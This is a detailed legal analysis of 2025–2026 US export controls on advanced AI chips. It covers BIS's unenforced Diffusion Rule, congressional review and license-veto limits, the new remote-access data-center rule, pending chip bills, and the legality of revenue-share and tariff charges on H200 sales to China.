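The Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for 18 months while BIS declined to enforce it. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before they can take effect. Congress then has a limited period in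 which it can use special procedures to reject them.

GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, a decision issued on May 12, 2026, that the press release was a rule. The Act takes its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies operate. That definition covers an agency statement with future effect that implements or prescribes law or policy. BIS's announcement applied to every exporter and described how the agency would act from then on.

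Commerce replied that the release was only the first step toward a new regulation. GAO agreed about the planned rescission, because Commerce had not yet completed the steps needed to repeal the rule. But GAO considered the instruction to enforcement staff already final, because Commerce had not issued it as a draft or asked for comments, and nothing further had to happen before officials followed it. Commerce also cited a court decision on when an agency's action is final enough for a company to sue. GAO considered the decision irrelevant because the Congressional Review Act concerns oversight by Congress.

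Commerce also argued that it had only decided how to use its enforcement powers. The Act exempts internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders, and Commerce compared its announcement to a 2018 Justice Department memo ordering "zero-tolerance" prosecution of people who crossed the border illegally. GAO had found that memo exempt because it left the migrants' legal rights and duties unchanged. But BIS's announcement in practice lifted license and reporting requirements and took away new exceptions that exporters could have used. Commerce had also told GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to describe as internal.

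GAO seems right, though the distinction is narrow. In 2024, GAO had found that a 12-month pause in penalties for missed student loan payments was exempt. Borrowers still owed the money, interest kept accruing, and the government planned to resume the penalties. Commerce could say that exporters' duties had not changed either, because the Diffusion Rule stayed legally in effect. But BIS set no end date and intended never to enforce the rule.

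GAO's decision did not force BIS to change anything, because GAO cannot order an agency to submit a rule and most courts have read the Congressional Review Act as barring lawsuits over compliance with it. Even if Congress had rejected the announcement, BIS would have kept much of its discretion over which cases to bring. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law in a particular case. The Court left open whether judges could review a general policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning the agency's duties.

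A company that sent a large order of chips to Poland without a license would have violated the text of a regulation that officials had promised not to enforce. If a later administration tried to punish the sale, the company could argue that it had relied on the promise, but the promise had not repealed the regulation. The law firm Pillsbury describes companies as having to make compliance decisions based on risk.

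When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters were also unsure whether the 2023 requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different section of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS confirmed that it still applied on May 31, 2026, more than a year later. Before then, a company that assumed otherwise could have sold restricted chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

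In BIS's defense, the Diffusion Rule's compliance date was only two days away, and companies would have wasted money preparing for a rule the administration meant to scrap. But BIS could have published a short regulation postponing the date. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual duty to seek comments first, and in November 2025 BIS published a rule to suspend its restrictions on companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. BIS sent a final rule on the Diffusion Rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

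### Why Congress cannot simply veto a license

Congress could use the Congressional Review Act to reject the November 2026 rule, but only as a whole. The Act treats a rejected rule as though it had never taken effect, so the Diffusion Rule would arguably come back. Rejection would also remove the new controls on data centers, which BIS could not reissue in substantially the same form without a new law.

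The Act excludes rules aimed at particular companies, so Congress can't use it to block individual licenses. If BIS allowed Nvidia to sell 50,000 H200s to one Chinese firm, for example, the Act would not apply. Representative Brian Mast introduced H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act, in December 2025. The bill would require the executive branch to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and other adversaries, and Congress would have 30 days to block a license by joint resolution. Congress already reviews major arms sales in a similar way.

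A joint resolution must pass both houses and go to the President, who can veto it. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), sponsors could not avoid this process by letting one or both houses cancel a license without the President.

Jagdish Chadha came to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the immigration statute let either house of Congress overrule such a decision, and in 1975 the House of Representatives did so. The Supreme Court held the one-house veto unconstitutional. The House's vote had changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress, so it was an exercise of legislative power, and the Constitution requires legislation to pass both houses and go to the President.

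If Congress voted to cancel a chip license, it would change the exporter's rights in the same way. It makes no difference that Congress created the licensing system, since Congress had also given the Attorney General the power to suspend deportations. Justice White argued in his *Chadha* dissent that Congress has to delegate broad powers to run a modern government, and that the veto let it keep some control over how officials used them. His argument fits chip controls well, because ECRA lets the executive choose the thresholds and countries, but a dissent is not binding law.

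This makes a license veto much weaker than it sounds. A President whose administration wants to approve a sale would probably veto a resolution blocking it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each house (67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted) to override the veto. In 2019, Congress passed three resolutions to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override him. The 30-day wait would still have some value because the public could debate a sale before any chips left the country.

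Congress has more control if it sets the conditions in advance. It can ban a class of exports by statute, or provide that no license takes effect until Congress passes a law approving it. Either is consistent with *Chadha*, and the President would need Congress's help to allow the sale. Congress can also require officials to certify certain facts before they issue a license.

### The bills in December 2026

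The defense bill for fiscal year 2027 takes this last approach. In July, lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to it (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The negotiated text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on December 8, contains the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). That article cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. As of December 9, none of the three was law.

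The negotiated version of the OVERWATCH Act seems to have dropped the license veto. WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) lists Senate sponsor Jim Banks's key provisions, which do not include a congressional vote on individual licenses. The bill would instead ban exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months. Before licensing less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce US supply, break existing rules on who may use the chips and for what, or give unauthorized parties remote access. Commerce could not issue blanket approvals.

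A certification is a weaker check than an independent review, because the department that wants to approve a sale would also do the certifying. Several of the conditions resemble those in BIS's January 2026 rule. Banks traces that rule's core principles to his earlier GAIN Act, which would have given American buyers priority. The Senate passed the act in 2025, but negotiators left it out of that year's final defense bill.

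The MATCH Act would push the executive to tighten controls on sales of chipmaking machines to China and to press allies to do the same, including the Netherlands, home of the leading maker of chip-printing machines. It would limit the government's freedom to leave exports uncontrolled, whereas the OVERWATCH Act limits its freedom to approve them.

If Congress put the January conditions into a statute, BIS could no longer remove them on its own. BIS replaced the presumption of denial for H200s by issuing a rule, and for now it could drop the new conditions the same way. If the defense bill becomes law, a President who wants to allow B200 sales to China before the ban expires will have to ask Congress.

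## Whether renting chips remotely counts as an export

Since November 2023, sellers have needed an export license to sell H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. If the Chinese company instead rents time on a Malaysian company's H100s, its engineers in Shanghai send code and data over the internet and get the results back, and no chip moves or changes owner. ECRA lets BIS license exports, reexports and in-country transfers of commodities, software and technology, and computing time does not obviously fit any of those terms.

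BIS did not restrict most such rentals until November 2026, when it adopted 15 C.F.R. § 744.24. The rule requires licenses for chips in foreign data centers that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Formally, BIS still regulates the chip and not the rental, so the rule's legality depends on how far BIS can use its authority over chips to control rentals.

### Why BIS treated cloud computing as a service

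BIS worked out its position in three advisory opinions, letters that answer a company's question about how the rules apply to it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarizes them. In 2009, BIS concluded that when a customer uses rented computing power to create controlled technology and then sends it abroad, the company renting out the computers "would not be the 'exporter'". In 2011, it added that a cloud company therefore needs no deemed export licenses for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data. In 2014, it decided that letting people run software in the cloud is not an export of the software, provided they do not download it.

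These opinions follow from the definition of an export. Someone who runs a job on a distant computer receives the results but not the computer.

Lawyers disagree about how much BIS conceded. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Data centers could therefore serve customers in countries to which the chips could not be exported. Latham & Watkins describe these opinions more narrowly, as answers to particular facts that BIS never meant as a complete set of rules. BIS has partly reversed itself on Wiley's reading, whereas on the narrower reading it had mainly decided who exports a customer's data or software and had not considered what it may ask before a chip is shipped.

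BIS has sometimes defined exports by access instead of movement. Since 2016, a company that stores unclassified technology on a foreign server has not exported it if the files are end-to-end encrypted to a set standard and the company did not deliberately store them in an arms-embargoed country. The export happens when someone gives a foreign person the password or key. The government could cite this rule as a precedent for defining exports by who can use something instead of where it is. But a person who opens a design file can learn and keep the technology, while a person who rents a chip keeps only what the chip computed.

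### What BIS could already reach

Some cloud services were restricted even under the old position. ECRA limits what US persons can do to support foreign weapons programs and intelligence agencies, and these limits apply to cloud companies. BIS's regulations define "support" to include performing a service that a person knows may assist such a program or agency. An American company that knowingly trained a model for Chinese military intelligence would therefore need a license even if it exported nothing.

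BIS also used its end-use controls. In a May 2025 policy statement, it warned that exporters might need a license to supply chips to a foreign cloud company if they knew the company would train models for Chinese customers for use in weapons or military intelligence. It added that a change in the use of chips already abroad could count as an in-country transfer. Section 744.24 applies the same idea to ordinary commercial customers.

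The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 addressed remote rental through the model that a customer trains. BIS published a warning sign for cloud companies in the United States, which was that a US subsidiary of a foreign company pays to train an advanced model and receives the weights (Faegre Drinker, 2025). If the customer then exported the weights without a required license, the cloud company might have aided and abetted a violation, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That theory mostly stopped applying when BIS rescinded the control on model weights.

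In January 2026, BIS set license conditions for chips such as the H200. The company receiving the chips had to screen its customers and block unauthorized remote access. The exporter had to list remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or owned by companies based there. ECRA lets BIS attach conditions to a license for the chip, so BIS did not have to call a rental an export. But these conditions apply only when the chip needs a license, and after May 2025 BIS was not enforcing a general license requirement for sales to Malaysia.

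### What section 744.24 covers

Under the new rule, a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or computers containing them, if it knows they are for a data center that will supply more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Indirect access counts, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a Singaporean reseller. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it considers them less of a threat.

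The EAR define "knowledge" more broadly than ordinary speech does. It includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A chip seller that hears a data center's main tenant is a Chinese AI developer cannot protect itself by not asking for the tenant's name. But the test applies at the time of the transaction, so a seller that checked properly and learned of a problem only afterward has not violated the rule.

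An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them stay just under the 12,000,000 threshold and 758 exceed it. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 334 exceed it. Because TPP measures speed, the threshold limits how much capacity Chinese customers can use at once, not how long they use it. At full speed, 757 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The TPP threshold therefore allows substantial commercial work but prevents training the largest models at one unlicensed site.

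An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting work between two of its buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the compute in "linked data centers", facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The test depends on how the data centers are connected rather than on who rents them, so a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators would apparently stay outside the rule, although it would struggle to train a single model across all three.

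It is less clear how to count several customers at one site. Two unrelated Chinese companies might each rent 400 H100s. BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one place to compute supplied to "an entity" and in another to "companies", so a cautious operator would count all 800 chips together.

The usual de minimis exception does not apply, so a foreign manufacturer that builds covered US-origin chips into its own servers cannot avoid the license requirement by showing that the chips are a small part of the servers' value.

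### One data center under the rule

Suppose an American cloud company owns a data center near Kuala Lumpur with 3,000 H100s. Being headquartered in the US can exempt the company from the separate license requirement for Malaysia, but not from section 744.24.

| What happens | TPP supplied to Chinese companies | License needed under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| The chips arrive, and only Malaysian banks plan to use them | 0 | No |
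| A company based in Shenzhen rents 500 H100s | 7,916,000 | No |
| Its Irish subsidiary asks for 300 more | 12,665,600 | Yes, before the operator supplies them |
| The operator provides those 300 from a linked site in Thailand instead | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| The company uses all 800 only to recommend products in its online shop | Exempt use | No |
| It switches the 800 to training a chatbot | 12,665,600 | Yes |
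| A supplier ships 1,000 more H100s for the banks, knowing about the chatbot | 12,665,600 | Apparently yes |

The last row may be the most surprising. BIS's description covers chips going to a data center that serves Chinese companies above the threshold, even if those particular chips won't serve them. One large Chinese customer could therefore create a license requirement for every later chip shipment to the building. This helps explain why Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping Chinese customers' compute separate from everyone else's.

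If the data center were in Virginia, the rule would probably not apply. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the requirement as covering any data center anywhere, and BIS also uses the words "wherever located". But only an export, reexport or in-country transfer requires a license, and neither shipping a chip to Virginia nor renting it out there counts as one. A Chinese company could apparently rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a license under section 744.24, although other laws might require the cloud company to identify its customer.

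### Whether a new customer is an "in-country transfer"

BIS has a strong case when it applies the rule to new shipments. Shipping a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport, and ECRA lets BIS require a license for it. Export officials have long asked how a buyer will use an item, and renting out chips is one such use. Challengers can fairly say that BIS's real target is the rental, but a power to license exports would be of little use if officials had to ignore what happens after delivery.

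Chips already in Malaysia are a harder case, because they don't move when the American company in the example takes on a Chinese customer. To require a license, BIS has to call the new rental an in-country transfer, which ECRA defines as a change in an item's end use or end user "within the same foreign country". Morrison Foerster notes that the rule covers such changes even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original export.

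The operator could argue that neither the end user nor the end use has changed. BIS's regulations define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, and a customer in Shanghai never receives a chip. The operator received the chips, still runs them, and still uses them to rent out compute.

BIS would do better to rely on a change in end use than on a change in end user. Chips that checked bank transactions for fraud last month and now train a Chinese company's model have been put to a different use. If renting out chips always counted as the same use, a data center could rent all its capacity to a foreign army without any change that BIS could regulate as a transfer. Congress probably did not want that result when it included changes of use in the definition of a transfer.

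But the operator can reasonably answer that, on BIS's theory, a busy data center might make thousands of in-country transfers a day, because cloud companies can move a chip from one customer's job to another's within minutes. The government can reply that most transfers need no license and that BIS has singled out only large ones for Chinese companies. That limits the practical burden, but it does not show that Congress used "transfer" so broadly.

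The phrase "within the same foreign country" is also ambiguous. If it refers to where the chip is, the rental of a chip in Malaysia fits. If it refers to where the change of user takes place, a switch from a bank in Kuala Lumpur to a company in Shanghai crosses a border. The first reading seems more natural because the definition concerns an item, but Congress wrote it with physical goods in mind and did not address a user in another country.

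BIS's past advisory opinions are a further problem for the government. The first cloud opinion was nine years old when Congress codified existing export practice in ECRA, so a challenger could argue that Congress accepted the view that renting out computers is a service. Under *Loper Bright*, an agency's interpretation also carries less weight if the agency has changed it. The opinions may not be decisive, because none dealt with a change in the end use of a controlled chip. Still, this part of the rule is much more open to challenge than the part on new shipments.

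### Services that began before the rule

BIS's argument is weakest when a data center's service hasn't changed. Data centers that already supplied Chinese companies with compute above the threshold must obtain a license, not just apply for one, by February 17, 2027 (90 days after November 19, 2026) if they want to continue. But a data center that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips for the same purpose is not exporting anything, and it is hard to find a change of use or user.

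The penalty BIS describes may reflect this difficulty. Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", but BIS does not say in that passage that continuing the service is itself a violation. BIS has clear authority over future chip shipments, and a cloud company that cannot buy new chips will eventually fall behind its competitors. The threat may therefore work even if a court would not let BIS punish the existing service directly.

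A related dispute concerns data centers that served Chinese companies before the rule. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of these deployments. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says that existing law requires a license to export advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China. BIS could use that wording to argue that a Malaysian operator already needed a license when it bought chips to serve a particular Chinese tenant, even if the tenant never owned them.

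Whether that is right depends on the older headquarters rule, which Crowell & Moring summarizes as applying to chips "destined for" Chinese companies. If a Chinese company chose the chips, paid for them in advance and controlled them completely, BIS could plausibly call the Malaysian owner a front. The argument is much weaker for an ordinary cloud company that bought its own chips and later found a Chinese customer. BIS calls section 744.24 a "logical extension of existing controls". If those controls had already covered ordinary rentals, BIS would have had little need to extend them.

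BIS had offered some data centers limited protection in May 2026. Export rules generally forbid companies to use or service items they know were exported illegally. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), "until further notice" the guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they may have received without a required license. Crowell & Moring say this protection applies to bona fide operators whose activities are consistent with the EAR, and advise companies with possible past violations to consider reporting themselves. The protection therefore does not excuse whoever shipped the chips.

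### Industry's objections and the government's reply

Operators also object to having to trace each customer's direct and indirect owners, decide which facilities are linked, and notice when a customer moves from an exempt use to one that needs a license. The last task may be the hardest, because a cloud company often does not inspect what its customers compute. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up compute as key issues for companies to raise before comments close on January 19, 2027. A company that needs a license to continue an existing service cannot wait for BIS to respond, because its deadline is four weeks after comments close.

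The government's main reply is that chip controls make little sense without the rule. If BIS bars a Chinese developer from buying 10,000 H100s, but the developer can rent that many across the border, it loses some convenience but little computing power. In its press release, BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries. It also argues that access to this much compute could help a rival develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage.

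This is a persuasive reason for the policy, but it does not settle whether BIS has the power to adopt it. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes its chairman, Representative John Moolenaar, praising the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes". BIS could close a loophole in its own regulations, but only Congress could close one in ECRA.

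### The Remote Access Security Act

Moolenaar had already cosponsored a bill to have Congress do it. Representative Mike Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, in April 2025, after the Senate failed to act on an earlier version that the House had passed in 2024. The House passed the new bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. In the Senate, David McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, which went to the Banking Committee. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed the legislation in late June. The act was not among the three chip measures reported in the negotiated defense bill in December. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

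The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that ECRA lets the President control and license. The House definition, quoted by Latham & Watkins, covers a foreign person who uses an item subject to US jurisdiction over a network from a different location. It applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would not itself impose a license requirement, so BIS would still have to write rules on which items, customers and uses to cover.

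These powers would go well beyond section 744.24. BIS could regulate a Chinese company's use of chips in Virginia, because the definition does not require the chips to be abroad. It could also regulate an existing service without finding a transfer. The bill covers more than chips, and it covers even negligent access, whereas section 744.24 requires knowledge. The Senate version's examples of dangers include training models that could help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out offensive cyber operations.

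The bill is narrower in one respect, because it applies to access by a "foreign person" and ECRA treats a company organized under US law as a US person. If a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary rented chips in Malaysia for its own staff in California, it might therefore fall outside the bill, but section 744.24 would count it because of its parent's headquarters.

Challengers will cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power it now claims. McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign companies train models remotely on US-controlled chips, and FDD Action wrote much the same. Other supporters were less definite. Moolenaar said the bill "makes it clear" that export control law covers cloud computing, which could mean that Congress was adding a power or confirming an existing one.

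Courts give such statements limited weight. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV Corporation* (1990), the Supreme Court warned against using later proposals to work out what an earlier Congress meant. It noted that Congress may fail to pass a bill because members think existing law already covers the subject. The House vote also differs from the history in *Youngstown*, where Congress had considered and rejected the power Truman claimed. Here the House voted overwhelmingly to grant the power, and the Senate had not voted.

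The bill suggests that many members thought BIS could not regulate remote access by itself. It is much weaker evidence about whether BIS may block a chip's shipment from Taiwan to a data center that will rent it to a Chinese company, because ECRA already covers that shipment. The government can accept McCormick's statement about rentals and still defend the rule for new chips. It would have more trouble defending the rule for a data center in Malaysia that has bought no new chips and has kept the same Chinese customer since 2025.

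## Charging companies for permission to export

In August 2025, President Trump added a payment to the usual conditions for an export license. He announced that Nvidia could sell its H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market, if it gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December he offered similar terms for the much faster H200 but raised the share to 25 percent. In January 2026 he turned that charge into a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

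The arrangement must comply with two statutes and the Constitution. ECRA bans license fees, Section 232, which the President cited for the tariff, limits his power over imports, and the Constitution bans taxes on exports. Congress could amend the two statutes to allow the arrangement but could not waive the constitutional ban, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

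### From a share of revenue to a tariff

The government put almost none of the 15 percent version into legal form. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August 2025 that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the money but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the deal as a model for other companies.

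Officials therefore had no statute to cite. They could have argued that Nvidia agreed to pay, but only the government can issue an export license, so a company that wants one has little choice. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that a payment to the Treasury in exchange for market access is a tax, which only Congress can impose. She relies on *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), in which the Supreme Court read a statute on agency charges as covering fees for specific services, not general revenue-raising. A charge of 15 percent of sales has no evident link to BIS's cost of reviewing an application. Trump also described the deal as a way to get Nvidia's chief executive "to pay us as a country something".

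The 25 percent version does cite a statute. On January 14, 2026, Trump signed Proclamation 11,002, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). It imposes a 25 percent duty on a narrow class of advanced chips, based on a Commerce Department investigation of chip imports that began in April 2025. BIS's new licensing rule for these chips, which requires testing in the United States, followed a day later.

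### One H200's route to China

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so without the testing condition Nvidia could ship it straight to China. The table follows one chip with an assumed customs value of $30,000. BIS may handle the application before or after the chip arrives, but the charge applies at the same point either way.

| Step | Rule | Payment to the government |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC finishes the chip in Taiwan | BIS's foreign direct product rule | None |
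| The chip enters the United States | Proclamation 11,002 | $7,500 |
| A private laboratory tests it | BIS's January 2026 rule | None |
| BIS considers the license application | ECRA | None |
| The chip leaves for China | Proclamation 11,002 | None, but no refund of the $7,500 |

The proclamation rules out drawback, as the last row shows, which is unusual. Drawback is a refund that often lets importers recover nearly all the duty they paid on goods they re-export.

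According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection, the duty applies to chips that importers enter "for consumption" or withdraw from a warehouse for that purpose. In customs law, entering goods for consumption means clearing them into the US market. Importers ordinarily owe no duty on goods that stay in a bonded warehouse or a foreign trade zone and then go abroad. The arrangement therefore raises money only if exporters formally clear their China-bound chips into the country. The proclamation does not expressly require them to do so, and it leaves the mechanics to customs officials.

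The duty applies only to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory speed between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, or to chips within a second, slightly higher pair of ranges. Morgan Lewis' *Section 232 investigations prompt trade negotiation* (2026) matches these ranges to Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Few other chips fall within them. The duty doesn't cover the H100, which has the same TPP as the H200 but slower memory, or the B200, which is too fast.

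Even an H200 is exempt from the duty if the importer intends it for one of many domestic uses. These include US data centers, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer products, factories and the public sector, and the Commerce Secretary can add more. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* therefore describes the duty as covering chips "not intended for use in the United States".

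Some domestic buyers may also owe the duty. The proclamation defines a US data center as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. An H200 draws up to about 700 watts, so a bank that put 10,000 of them in its own new facility would need about 7 megawatts for the chips, plus power for cooling and other equipment, which is far below the threshold. The bank could try the broadly defined exemption for research and development or ask the Commerce Secretary for relief. Otherwise it would apparently owe the duty. Such cases may be rare, but they matter a good deal to the government's defense, because a tariff that some domestic buyers also pay looks less like a charge for an export license.

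### Whether the tariff is a license fee

Under section 4815(c) of ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting those words.

The ban on charging for export license applications fits the 15 percent arrangement fairly well, because Trump offered the licenses on condition that Nvidia paid. The government could argue that the ban covers only charges for handling an application, and that a share of later sales is a charge for something else. But it is hard to see why Congress would have prohibited a $100 filing fee while leaving BIS free to ask for millions of dollars once it had decided to approve a license.

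The tariff is a closer case. Customs officials, rather than BIS, collect it, and they do so under a different statute. A company that imported H200s for testing would owe the duty even if BIS then refused the export license, while a company that made the same chips in Arizona could get a license without paying the duty. The government can also argue that Congress distinguishes a "fee" from a "duty" and used only "fee" in ECRA.

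Dong replies that the administration has only moved the collection of the fee from licensing to customs. BIS won't grant the license unless the chip comes to the United States, and the President taxes it for entering. Trump said of the H200 sales that the United States was "getting 25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value". Dong concludes that the duty is an illegal fee. The Congressional Research Service says only that the duty's consistency with ECRA is "debatable", noting that the phrase "in connection with" could extend to fees imposed under a different statute.

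Dong seems to have the better reading of the ban's purpose, since Congress evidently did not want the government to make money from licensing. But a judge could agree with her that section 4815(c) is a plain command and still doubt her claim that the tariff plainly breaks it, because the section refers to three stages of an application and the government has, at least formally, separated the payment from all of them. The clarity of the violation matters more than usual here because ECRA bars most ordinary judicial review.

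### Whether the tariff adjusts imports

Section 232 applies when the Commerce Secretary finds that an article enters the country "in such quantities or under such circumstances" as to threaten national security. The President may then "adjust the imports" of that article.

The Supreme Court decided in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976) that the President's statutory power to "adjust" imports can include charging money. Presidents had long used the statute to limit oil imports with quotas. In 1975, President Ford raised the license fees that importers paid on each barrel, to reduce the country's dependence on foreign oil. Several states and utility companies sued, arguing that to "adjust" imports meant to limit their quantity directly. The Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that fees and quotas both act directly on imports, one through price and the other through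 quantity, and that the statute's history showed Congress had expected Presidents to have both tools.

*Algonquin* is the government's best precedent. In February 2026, the Court struck down tariffs imposed under a different statute but repeated that Section 232 authorizes duties. So the President may impose a tariff on chips. Whether he may impose this particular tariff depends on a caveat in *Algonquin*, where the Court called its holding limited and warned that it did not approve every action with "even a remote impact on imports".

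Ford's fees gave refiners a reason to buy less foreign oil. In the chip case, Commerce found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs and depends on foreign suppliers for the rest. Yet the proclamation exempts most of the chips that Americans import for their own use and taxes chips that will leave the country within weeks or months. The taxed chips do not increase American dependence on foreign supply. They enter the country only because BIS did not let Nvidia ship them directly from Taiwan, so the arrangement as a whole increases chip imports. The Congressional Research Service sums up the critics' view as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs".

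The technical limits add to the difficulty because officials chose two narrow ranges that fit the chips in the export deal. If they wanted to move production of advanced AI chips to the United States, they would have had more reason to tax the newer, more powerful B200. Trump had also announced the first version of the deal four months before he received Commerce's report.

In the government's defense, the tariff is only the first step of a larger plan. The Commerce Secretary recommended negotiating with foreign governments and imposing a narrow tariff at once, followed by broader tariffs on chips with credits for companies that invest in American production. Exempting data centers in the meantime makes sense under that plan, because a country without its own supply would hurt itself by taxing the chips it needs most. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced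 Computing Chips* (2026), a fact sheet released in January, likewise presents the tariff as part of the administration's support for the domestic chip industry. A manufacturer that wants to sell H200s to China can avoid the duty by making them in the United States, which gives it some incentive to do so. That incentive is probably small, because the H200 is an older chip and its maker is already moving factory capacity to newer ones, but Section 232 does not require a tariff to be effective.

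Judges have also given Presidents broad discretion under this statute. In *Transpacific Steel v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court upheld Trump's doubling of tariffs on Turkish steel, though importers argued that he had acted after the statutory deadlines. Courts have generally been unwilling to question a President's judgment about what national security requires. *Loper Bright* may reduce that discretion over the meaning of "adjust", but it would be less helpful to a challenger who disputes Commerce's factual findings.

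Dong believes Section 232 does not authorize the tariff, because in practice it extracts revenue from exports. The Congressional Research Service calls the question debatable. A challenger would have a serious argument, but would need the court to look past a formal finding of a national security threat and consider the tariff's purpose, which courts have rarely done under Section 232.

### Whether the duty is a tax on exports

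The Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State". The government can ban an export or license it on strict conditions, but it cannot tax it. The President's power to refuse a sale therefore does not include the power to charge for allowing it.

The Supreme Court has applied the Export Clause to more than taxes on the goods themselves. In *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), it struck down a ten-cent stamp tax on export bills of lading, the documents a carrier issues when it accepts goods for shipment. Every export shipment needed one, so the tax burdened exporting. The Court applied similar reasoning to a tax on marine insurance for exports in *Thames & Mersey Marine Insurance Co. v. United States* (1915), because exporters could hardly ship goods overseas without insuring them.

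In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the government asked the Court to abandon the insurance ruling. IBM had bought insurance from foreign companies for products it shipped abroad, and the Internal Revenue Service had charged a tax that applied generally to policies from foreign insurers. The government argued that the tax should be valid because it did not single out exports. The Court had already interpreted a separate clause, which restricts state taxes on imports and exports, to allow some general taxes of this kind. But the Court refused, 6 to 2, to loosen the federal ban in the same way. A federal tax on goods in the course of exportation is therefore invalid even if it applies equally to other goods.

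Congress may impose general taxes that affect exporters less directly. *Peck & Co. v. Lowe* (1918) upheld an income tax on a company that mostly exported, because the tax applied to its net income from all sources and not to its shipments.

The government may also charge exporters for services. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court distinguished these fees from taxes. Congress had charged shippers 0.125 percent of the value of their cargo to pay for maintaining harbors. The government called the charge a user fee, but the Court unanimously held that it was a tax as applied to exports. A valid user fee must fairly match what the exporter uses, and cargo value is a poor measure of harbor use. Shipping a crate of expensive electronics requires no more dredging than shipping a crate of cheap shoes the same size, but the owner of the electronics paid far more.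 The Court suggested that a fee could depend on factors such as a ship's size and its time in port.

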